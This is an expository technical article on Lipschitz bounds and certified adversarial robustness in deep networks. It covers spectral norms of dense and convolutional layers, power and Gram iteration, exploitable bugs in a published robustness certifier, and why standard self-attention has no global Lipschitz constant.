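# Lipschitz constants of deep networks with attention layers: how architecture sets the robustness bound, and why the bound is usually loose

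## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it guarantee robustness?

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 10, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.1. The constant matters in machine learning mainly because of adversarial examples, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes as inputs with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant makes it possible to prove, for a given input, that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer.

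Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the best-known demonstration in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, labelled correctly, and used an optimizer to find very small changes that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. The changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and AlexNet labelled all the altered images in their illustration "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though it made the images hardly readable.

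Noise tests therefore reveal little about the worst case. Attacks, which are algorithms that search for adversarial examples, reveal more. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.5 proves that the smallest harmful change is at most 0.5, but a failed attack proves nothing, since a better one may succeed. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks give an upper bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model, whereas security requires a lower bound. A guarantee provides that lower bound, a distance the input can move in any direction without changing the predicted class.

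### The constant and the Jacobian

Write f for the function that turns an input vector x into a vector of scores, one per class. The function is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L. Any proven upper bound on it is a Lipschitz bound, and may be far larger than the constant. The double bars denote a norm, a measure of length, which here is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) unless the text names another norm. The main alternative for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single pixel. In an image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.036 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.036 but a Euclidean distance of about 1, because the square root of 784 is 28 and the Euclidean distance is therefore 28 times the change in each pixel.

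It is impossible to check the inequality for every pair of inputs, but the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function f can also be expressed using its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a tiny step δ from x, the output changes by roughly the Jacobian at x times δ. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value. On an open convex set, the Lipschitz constant is exactly the supremum (the least upper bound) of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the set.

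On a convex set, the Lipschitz constant of f equals the supremum of its Jacobian norm. Along the straight line from x to y, each small step changes the output by at most the local Jacobian norm times the step's length, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance from x to y. Conversely, where the Jacobian has norm s, a tiny step in the most-stretched direction changes the output by almost exactly s times the step's length, so the constant cannot be lower than s. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the convexity condition, which ensures that the straight line stays inside the set. In a horseshoe-shaped region, two points can be close together across the gap while f increases gradually along the long path between them inside the region. The change in f divided by the distance across the gap can then be larger than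 every Jacobian norm inside the region.

Many networks have kinks where no Jacobian exists, usually because they use the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) handles kinks with a generalized Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of them. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest norm among those matrices, so including the kinks doesn't change the supremum, and *LipBaB* (2021) takes it over the smooth points alone.

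A Lipschitz constant depends on the set over which one takes the supremum. The global constant covers the whole input space. A local constant covers a neighbourhood of one input, such as the small ball used in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022). As the ball shrinks to a point, the local constant approaches the Jacobian norm at that point. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, explain why the local version is more informative. An ideal robust classifier is almost flat within each class and steep at the borders between classes, so its global constant reflects the borders even for an input far from any of them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. However, a local constant supports claims only about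 perturbations that stay inside its ball.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. If a network gives "cat" a score of 3.0 and the runner-up, "dog", a score of 1.6, the margin is 1.4. The prediction can change only if another class's score reaches that of "cat", and a Lipschitz bound limits how much the gap between two scores can shrink for an input change of a given size.

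Let L be any Lipschitz bound on f. A perturbation δ moves the whole score vector by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. Suppose an adversary could choose the direction of that movement freely. Spending all of it on lowering the "cat" score would close the gap by L‖δ‖, and so would spending all of it on raising "dog". Splitting the movement works better, because Euclidean length adds squares. The adversary can lower "cat" by L‖δ‖/√2 and raise "dog" by the same amount, and the score vector has still moved by only L‖δ‖ in total. The gap has meanwhile closed by twice L‖δ‖/√2, which is √2 · L‖δ‖. No other split closes more of it. The same limit holds for every rival class, so the prediction cannot change as long as

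‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this form of the bound for the scores before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ at once, so the factor becomes 2, which agrees with the general formula in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

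With a margin of 1.4 and L = 10, the certified radius is 1.4 / (1.414 × 10), or about 0.099. With L = 10,000, it is about 0.000099. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change, one pixel by one level, has size 1/255, or about 0.0039. A radius of 0.099 covers a shift of one pixel by 25 levels. A radius of 0.000099 covers no change that the image file could contain, so the guarantee is true but useless. At this margin, the guarantee becomes useless once L exceeds about 250. The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it, because both grow tenfold.

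Bounding the difference between two scores directly avoids the √2. Hein and Andriushchenko divide the gap between the predicted class's score and each rival's by the local Lipschitz constant of that difference. They take the smallest result, capped at the radius of the ball where the local constant holds. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary. The general formula is cruder because it allows for the predicted class's score falling and the rival's rising at the fastest joint rate the Lipschitz constant permits, which may never happen in a particular network.

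The guarantee requires L to be at least as large as the true constant. If L is too large, the radius is smaller than necessary but still valid, whereas if L is too small, the radius may contain an adversarial example. Computing the Jacobian at many sampled points and using the largest norm as L therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. That norm is only a lower bound on the true constant, since the network may be steeper between the samples.

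Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to close this gap with a score called CLEVER, which estimates the largest gradient near an input by applying extreme value theory to gradients at random points around it. Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. He considered a fragile network with a rounding step in front that snaps each pixel to one of 255 steps per unit. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are almost surely zero and the network gets a high CLEVER score, although it is about as easy to fool as before. Because a function with jumps is not Lipschitz, Goodfellow also considered a version with steep ramps in place of the jumps. Narrowing the ramps increases the true Lipschitz constant but makes a sample less likely to land on one.

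The counterexample is artificial, and Goodfellow grants that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates when the user knows what is flattening the gradients and can remove it. He objects that the user can't tell from a good score whether the gradients have been flattened. Sampled norms can still legitimately be used to show how much further an upper bound could be lowered.

### Robust, certifiable, and how to count each

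Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network is robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input alters its prediction, and certifiable if some computation can prove this. A network may be very hard to fool yet impossible to certify. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, its certified radii are tiny and it is fragile.

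A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable. If the network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the formula gives the "dog" label a large certified radius. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy at that radius. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, is an upper estimate.

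A certified radius can be much smaller than the perturbations a network withstands under attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network to have large certified radii on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The certified radius was above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under an attack with perturbations of size 0.2, about seven times as large, the network still classified 86.9% of the images correctly. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the difference comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak attack.

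Relying on the empirical figure alone is risky. Adversarial training, the standard empirical defence, trains a network on the worst perturbations an attack can find, but this search is only approximate, so the result carries no guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, proved inadequate soon after the acceptances were public. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, call attacks and defences a game of cat and mouse, which certificates are meant to end.

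Lipschitz bounds are one of several ways to certify robustness. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so in practice it only works on small networks. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and Delattre and Cao say it needs 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input. Once a Lipschitz bound is known, certifying an input takes a single pass through the network, because that pass produces the margin.

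### Early history and the layers involved

The idea dates to the 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues reported the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet and noted that the product of the layer constants bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They pointed out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that such examples exist. They did not use the bound to calculate a robustness radius for a particular image.

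In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko gave what they present as the first formal robustness guarantees for individual inputs. They worked out the neural-network case only for a single hidden layer, because the computation their method needs grows rapidly with depth. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues combined the margin with a global bound, which is less precise but which they could compute for large networks. They also trained networks to increase the certified radius. During training they added √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they wanted, so the correct class had to outscore the others by at least that much. On a small network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

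Such global certificates start from bounds on the individual layers, and three kinds matter most here. A dense layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. An attention layer takes in vectors called tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of an image. It applies a linear transformation to all the tokens and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results.

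Unlike a dense or convolutional layer, whose weights are fixed after training, an attention layer computes its averaging weights from each input. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) writes the weight that token x_i gives to token x_j as proportional to exp(x_iᵀAᵀx_j), where A is a trained matrix. Because of this dependence on the input, standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses local constants instead.

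## How sensitive is a single dense or convolutional layer?

A dense layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b turns an input x into Wx + b. For two inputs x and y, b cancels and the outputs differ by W(x − y), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. This value is exact, and it is the same around every input because the layer's Jacobian is W everywhere.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns (1, 1), a vector of length 1.414, into (3, 9), a vector of length 9.487, so it stretches that direction by a factor of 6.708. It turns (1, −1) into (3, −1), a stretch of only 2.236. These two factors are the matrix's singular values, and the matrix stretches every other direction by something in between. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is the larger singular value, 6.708.

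The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easier to compute. Here it is √(9 + 16 + 25), or 7.071. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm, and a certificate based on it is valid. But for a large matrix it can be much larger than the spectral norm. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent standard normal numbers has a Frobenius norm of about 1,000 and a spectral norm of about 63. Using the Frobenius norm for that one layer would make every certified radius about 16 times smaller.

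### Activations, pooling and batch normalization

An activation function usually acts on each number separately, so its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so its constant is 1. Luo and colleagues list constants of 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, which is common in transformers, the networks built around attention layers. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and its slope is steepest at x = √2. Because its constant is above 1, GELU can slightly magnify a change. If a bound multiplies the constants of successive layers, twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3.

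Luo and colleagues also correct the Lipschitz constants of the sigmoid and the softmax. Earlier papers gave 1 for both, but the exact values are 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax. The old values produced valid bounds that were larger than necessary.

Max pooling replaces each small window of an image with its largest value, which changes by no more than the largest change inside the window. If the windows don't overlap, each pixel affects at most one output, and the constant is 1. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, a pixel can lie in four windows and be the maximum in all of them. Changing that pixel by 0.1 then changes four outputs by 0.1 each, a Euclidean distance of 0.2, so the constant is 2. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, give a rule that uses the number of overlapping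 windows instead of its square root. The rule gives a bound of 4 here, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

Batch normalization rescales each channel, which is one of the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs. During training, the scale depends on the other inputs in the batch, but at inference the network uses a stored mean and variance, so the operation is a fixed multiplication and shift. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value across channels of |γ| / √(σ² + ε), where γ is a learned scale, σ² is the stored variance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A channel with γ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 magnifies changes about tenfold. Delattre and colleagues remark that bounds on whole networks rarely include this constant. A bound that omits it is invalid whenever the constant exceeds 1. One can also fold the fixed scales into the weights of the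 preceding layer and compute a single spectral norm for the pair, which is never larger than the product of the two constants.

### A convolution is a large matrix with a small description

Like a dense layer, a convolutional layer is linear apart from its constant term, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of a matrix. That matrix has one row for every output value and one column for every input value. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a grid of 56 × 56 positions, it has about 40 billion entries. A 3 × 3 kernel (the layer's grid of weights) supplies only 36,864 different weights, so nearly all the entries are zero, and the rest repeat the same weights in shifted positions.

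A strip of four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let the kernel be (1, 2, 1), so that each output is twice the pixel plus its two neighbours. The pixels at the ends each lack a neighbour. Circular padding supplies one by joining the ends of the strip, which gives a matrix with the rows (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 2). Some inputs pass through this matrix with their shape unchanged:

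| Input | Output | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The four inputs are perpendicular to one another, and every possible strip is a combination of them. The largest stretch is therefore the largest factor in the table, so the Lipschitz constant is 4.

These inputs are waves of increasing frequency, and the same method works for any convolution with circular padding. Shifting a wave around the loop changes only its phase, and a convolution is a weighted sum of shifts, so a wave of one frequency comes out as a wave of the same frequency. With several channels, the layer also mixes the waves across channels, and a small matrix describes this mixing at each frequency, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The Fourier transform,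 which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, splits the huge matrix into these small ones, and the spectral norm of the layer is the largest of their spectral norms. In the 56 × 56 example, there are 3,136 matrices of size 64 × 64. Sedghi, Gupta and Long used this split in 2019 to compute the singular values exactly, though Delattre and colleagues found the method too slow for large networks.

The spectral norm of a kernel reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel can underestimate the convolutional layer's Lipschitz constant. Delattre and colleagues call this norm a loose proxy and trace it to Miyato and colleagues, who used it in 2018. For example, the kernel (1, 2, 1) becomes a single row with a norm of √6, or about 2.45, but the layer's true constant is 4. The reshaped matrix describes the output at only one position, while each pixel influences the outputs at three positions.

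For an ordinary convolution that moves one pixel at a time, any error in the shortcut is an underestimate, which makes the layer look more robust than it is. The reshaped kernel is a submatrix of the layer's full matrix, so its norm cannot be larger. For a k × k kernel, the true constant can be up to k times the shortcut's value. For example, the 3 × 3 blur kernel with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1) has a reshaped norm of 6 and a true constant of 16 under circular padding.

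Most networks instead surround the image with zeros, so the ends of the strip no longer meet and the Fourier split isn't exact. With zero padding, the constant for the strip of four pixels falls from 4 to 3.618, and for a strip of 32 pixels it is 3.991. The difference usually shrinks as the image grows. Circular padding doesn't always give the larger value, because it allows only waves that fit a whole number of times around the loop, and the largest stretch may occur at a frequency between two of these.

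### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

For a large matrix, a full singular value decomposition, which computes all the singular values, is expensive. Power iteration is the classic way to find only the largest:

1. Draw a random vector u and rescale it to length 1.
2. Multiply u by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat step 2 a chosen number of times.
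4. Return the length of Wu as the estimate.

Each round multiplies the part of u along the most-stretched direction by the square of the largest singular value, and every other part by the square of a smaller one, so after enough rounds u points almost entirely along that direction. In the 2 × 2 example, the squares are 45 and 5. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates of the largest singular value are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is 6.7082.

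All these estimates are too low because power iteration can't overestimate the maximum stretch. Since u has length 1, the length of Wu is the factor by which W stretches u, which can't exceed the maximum. Starting from (1, −1), power iteration would return 2.236 at every step, because that vector has no component along (1, 1), the direction W stretches most. A random start almost always has some component along that direction, but convergence is slow if that component is small or if the two largest singular values are close.

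Delattre and colleagues measured the error on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. After 10 rounds, the estimate was 3.3% too low on average. These errors compound across layers. If ten layers each have a norm 3.3% above its estimate, the product of the estimates is about 28% too low and the certified radius about 39% too large. The product of the true norms is usually larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, which may offset the error, but the certified radius is no longer guaranteed.

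The error can invalidate an upper bound that is correct in theory. Singla and colleagues proved such a bound for convolutional layers, which requires the spectral norms of four reshaped versions of the kernel. Their published code computes those norms by power iteration. When Delattre and colleagues ran it on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, it returned a supposed upper bound of 2.03 for one layer, below the reference value of 2.05.

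### Gram iteration approaches it from above

Delattre and colleagues proposed an alternative called Gram iteration, which reduces the Frobenius norm's excess over the largest singular value. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with its Gram matrix, MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After t steps, each singular value σ has become σ raised to the power 2ᵗ. The method then takes the 2ᵗ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm.

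The Frobenius norm of the final matrix is at least as large as its spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound on the true value after any number of steps. It also converges quickly, because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value much larger relative to the others. In the 2 × 2 example, the singular values contribute 45 and 5 to the squared Frobenius norm at the start, 2,025 and 25 after one step, and about 4.1 million and 625 after two. The corresponding bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083. The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal. With 1,000 equal singular values, the initial Frobenius norm is 31.6 times the true value, but after ten steps the bound is only 0.34% too large.

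The squared numbers soon grow too large for a computer to store, so the practical version divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at every step and restores the accumulated factors at the end. On the random matrices, Delattre and colleagues obtained these average errors and times on a graphics processor:

| Method | Steps | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3% | 1.1 ms |
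| Power iteration | 100 | −0.14% | 10.3 ms |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −0.0002% | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration | 12 | +0.0000000004% | 2.1 ms |

The full decomposition took 1.47 seconds. A practical disadvantage of Gram iteration is that it requires the matrix itself, whereas power iteration only multiplies vectors by the matrix and can therefore use the convolution directly. For convolutional layers, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small Fourier matrices in parallel. On ResNet-18, this took 1 to 2.4 milliseconds per layer and matched the exact values for circular padding to within 0.01, while the method of Sedghi, Gupta and Long took 2.8 to 18 seconds per layer.

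However, the 2023 bound holds only for circular padding, and ResNet-18 uses zero padding. For one layer with 128 input and 128 output channels, the table in Delattre and colleagues' paper lists a bound of 4.39 and a zero-padding reference of 4.41, although they write that their bound was always above the reference. The reference comes from power iteration, so the true constant should be at least 4.41.

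*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) derives a factor that scales the circular bound so that it also holds for zero padding. The factor approaches 1 as the image grows relative to the kernel. The paper also gives a version of Gram iteration for zero padding that needs no Fourier transform. It repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself, which has the same effect as forming the Gram matrix of the large matrix, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the image. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), it returns 4, the limiting value for a very long strip, while the exact value for four pixels is 3.618.

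Delattre and colleagues compared several methods with the exact zero-padding norm on random 3 × 3 kernels with up to 32 channels. Six steps of the new version gave the most accurate results, while 100 rounds of power iteration still underestimated the norm. They also use the new version to rescale layers so that each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

### Errors in the code of a certifier

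A certificate's validity depends on the code that computes it as well as on the formula. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced globally robust (GloRo) networks in 2021 and released code that trains and certifies them. For each pair of classes, the method bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change. The bound is the product of the spectral norms of all layers except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If the predicted class's margin over any other class is too small for the chosen radius, an extra output has the highest score, which marks the prediction as uncertified.

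Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in this code, beyond its reliance on power iteration:

- **Rescaling.** To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 0.000000001 to the length of the vector before dividing by it in each round of power iteration. If a layer has small weights, the vector can be much shorter than this number, and the estimated norm comes out too low.
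- **Ties.** The code is supposed to ignore the winning class when it looks for the strongest rival, but it ignores every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic, the limited-precision arithmetic that computers normally use, gives a Lipschitz bound of 0. The code then certifies every prediction at every radius.

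To exploit the rescaling flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network remained equally fragile, but the small weights made the certifier overstate the network's robustness. At a radius of 1.58, the certified accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

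The attack requires someone to tamper with the weights, for instance before posting a supposedly robust model online, but the flaw with ties can be triggered by a suitable input alone. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs that made all the scores zero in networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

They then wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. It uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts them off at 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also approximates square roots from above, so this can only increase the Lipschitz bound.

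For a GloRo network trained on MNIST without tampering, the new certifier certified 95.74% of the test predictions at a radius of 0.3, and the original code certified 95.76%. The difference was 0.05 percentage points for the Fashion-MNIST network and 0.30 for the CIFAR-10 network. The flaws therefore give little reason to doubt results from ordinary weights, but they matter a great deal when the model or its inputs come from an untrusted source. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training and recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

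Computing the Lipschitz bounds on a laptop took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only dense ReLU networks without constant terms. Its proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, so the guarantee doesn't cover rounding errors in the network itself.

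## Why does standard attention have no global Lipschitz constant?

For a dense or convolutional layer, a single spectral norm limits how much the layer can magnify a change to any input. This doesn't work for an attention layer, because its averaging weights depend on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that in standard attention, this dependence leaves no limit on how much the layer can magnify a change.

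### How attention computes its output

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer and its form of attention in 2017. The layer takes in n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector of d numbers, and returns n vectors. A single attention head has three trained matrices, Q, K and V, and works in four steps:

1. Multiply each token by Q, K and V to get its query, its key and its value, which are vectors of k numbers.
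2. For each pair of tokens i and j, take the dot product of the query of i and the key of j, and divide it by √k. The result is the score sᵢⱼ.
3. For each token i, apply the softmax to its n scores: exponentiate each score and divide by the sum of the exponentials. This gives n positive weights Pᵢⱼ that sum to one.
4. Return, as output i, the average of all the values with these weights, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ.

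The n × n matrix P is the attention map. A token whose scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The queries and keys affect the output only through the scores sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ, where A = KᵀQ/√k.

Multi-head attention runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. It then joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another trained matrix. The language model BERT, for example, has 12 heads per layer and represents each token as 768 numbers, so each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. Models that generate text usually add a mask, which limits each token to using information from itself and earlier tokens.

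### The two parts of the Jacobian

If the attention map were fixed, a head would be a linear layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most √n · ‖V‖. The factor √n is there because all n outputs may attend to the same token. A change in that token then appears in all n outputs, and n equal changes have a Euclidean length √n times that of one.

But the attention map changes with the tokens. Suppose each token xⱼ moves by a tiny vector εⱼ. By the product rule, output i changes by approximately

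V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ + V Σⱼ (change in Pᵢⱼ) xⱼ.

The first sum averages the token changes using the old attention weights, and the second applies the weight changes to the old tokens. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) splits the derivative in the same way.

The change in the weights follows from the softmax. Raising all the scores of token i equally has no effect, because only differences between scores matter. The weight Pᵢⱼ therefore changes by Pᵢⱼ times the change in sᵢⱼ minus the weighted average change in all of token i's scores. Write mᵢ for the weighted average of the tokens, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ. The second sum then becomes

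V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ) · (change in sᵢⱼ).

A score is a product of two tokens, so it changes when either of them moves. Moving token i changes its query and adds xⱼᵀAεᵢ to the score, while moving token j changes its key and adds xᵢᵀAᵀεⱼ. Putting both into the sum gives the whole Jacobian:

change in output i ≈ V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ + V Cᵢ A εᵢ + V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(xᵢᵀAᵀεⱼ),

where Cᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mᵢ)ᵀ.

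*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* credits Kim and colleagues with the first closed formula for this Jacobian. The matrix Cᵢ is the covariance of the tokens when token j has probability Pᵢⱼ. If each token is a single number, Cᵢ is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights.

The variance enters because a change in the query of token i shifts attention weight from some tokens to others. This has no effect on the average if all the tokens are equal. When the tokens are farther apart, the same change in the query shifts more weight, and each unit of shifted weight moves the average further. Doubling the distances between the tokens therefore quadruples the effect, as long as the attention weights before the change are the same.

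### Three tokens on a line

The smallest useful example has three one-dimensional tokens, 0, t and −t, with Q = K = V = 1. The first token has a score of 0 with every token, so its weights are all 1/3 and its output is 0.

Now move the first token from 0 to a tiny number δ. Its scores become δ², tδ and −tδ. To first order in δ, its weights become 1/3, (1 + tδ)/3 and (1 − tδ)/3, and its output becomes

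δ/3 + t(1 + tδ)/3 − t(1 − tδ)/3 = (1/3 + 2t²/3) δ.

The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore 1/3 + 2t²/3. The 1/3 comes from the change in the token's own value, and 2t²/3 is the variance of the three tokens.

| t | Derivative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | about 6,667 |

At t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. With smaller weights, the derivative still grows with t, but t must be larger for it to reach the same size. If the product of the query and key weights is 0.0001 instead of 1, the derivative is still 67 at t = 1,000.

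### The theorem and its proof

Kim and colleagues use the same idea for any number of tokens of any dimension:

1. Set one token, xᵢ, to zero. Its query is then zero, its scores are all zero and its weights are all 1/n, wherever the other tokens are.
2. In the Jacobian of output i, the last term contains xᵢ and vanishes, and the first term merely averages the changes. The middle term, V Cᵢ A εᵢ, remains.
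3. Because the weights are uniform, Cᵢ is the ordinary covariance of the tokens. Moving the other tokens apart makes it as large as one likes.
4. The Jacobian norm therefore has no upper limit. The Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the Jacobian norm at any input, so no finite constant exists.

In step 3, the tokens must move apart in a direction that neither V nor A cancels. Such a direction exists whenever both matrices are non-zero. The result holds in every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, because for a fixed number of tokens, the Jacobian norm is unbounded whenever one of the Jacobian's entries is.

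Some models, including BERT, add constant vectors to the queries and keys, but this doesn't generally give attention a finite Lipschitz constant. If Q has full rank, some token's query cancels the added vector, and that token can replace the zero token in the proof. A causal mask doesn't help either, because the last token still attends to all the others and can be the zero token.

Kim and colleagues extend the theorem to several heads in one line, arguing that the final output is a linear combination of the heads' outputs. Strictly, this also requires that the heads don't cancel. If two heads are identical and the final matrix subtracts one from the other, the output is zero for every input and the Lipschitz constant is 0, although none of the weight matrices is zero. Training is very unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation. When the heads don't cancel, the same proof works, because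 a zero token has uniform attention weights in every head at once.

Numerical results agree with the theorem. When Kim and colleagues used an optimizer to search for inputs with the largest Jacobian norm, the norm diverged. *How Smooth Is Attention?* places one token at zero and splits the rest between two opposite points at distance R. The local Lipschitz constant at this input grows in proportion to R².

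Kim and colleagues also tested a practical consequence. If a layer's Lipschitz constant is below 1, adding the layer's output to its input gives a function that a simple iteration can always invert. They took randomly initialized attention with 8 heads and 64 tokens, multiplied its output by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and set one token to zero. The iteration failed to recover the inputs. This shows that the steep region can make the iteration fail at ordinary weights, though it doesn't prove that no inverse exists.

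Kim and colleagues prove that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant by identifying inputs at which the Jacobian itself grows. Two shorter explanations are incomplete. Brau and colleagues argue informally that the weights applied to the input are not fixed. Changing weights are the source of the problem, but a variant of attention that scores tokens by distance also computes its weights from the tokens and can have a finite constant. Luo and colleagues reason that the known upper bound grows with the size of the input, but this alone is not a proof, because an upper bound can grow while the true constant stays small.

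### Why weight norms alone cannot give a bound

A dense layer's Lipschitz constant is bounded by the spectral norm of its weights, but a theorem by Kim and colleagues rules out any such bound for standard attention. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) nevertheless states one. Its lemma assumes that the query, key and value matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and concludes that the Lipschitz constant of attention is at most √d/√k, which is 1 when d and k are equal. The paper refers to Kim and colleagues for the full computation.

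The three-token example refutes the lemma. All three weights and both dimensions are 1, so the lemma gives a constant of at most 1, yet the derivative is 67 at t = 10. The lemma's proof combines a Lipschitz constant for the softmax with the scaling factor √k. It leaves out two multiplications by the tokens, one when the scores are computed as products of tokens and one when the softmax weights multiply the values. Both factors grow with the tokens, whatever the weight norms are.

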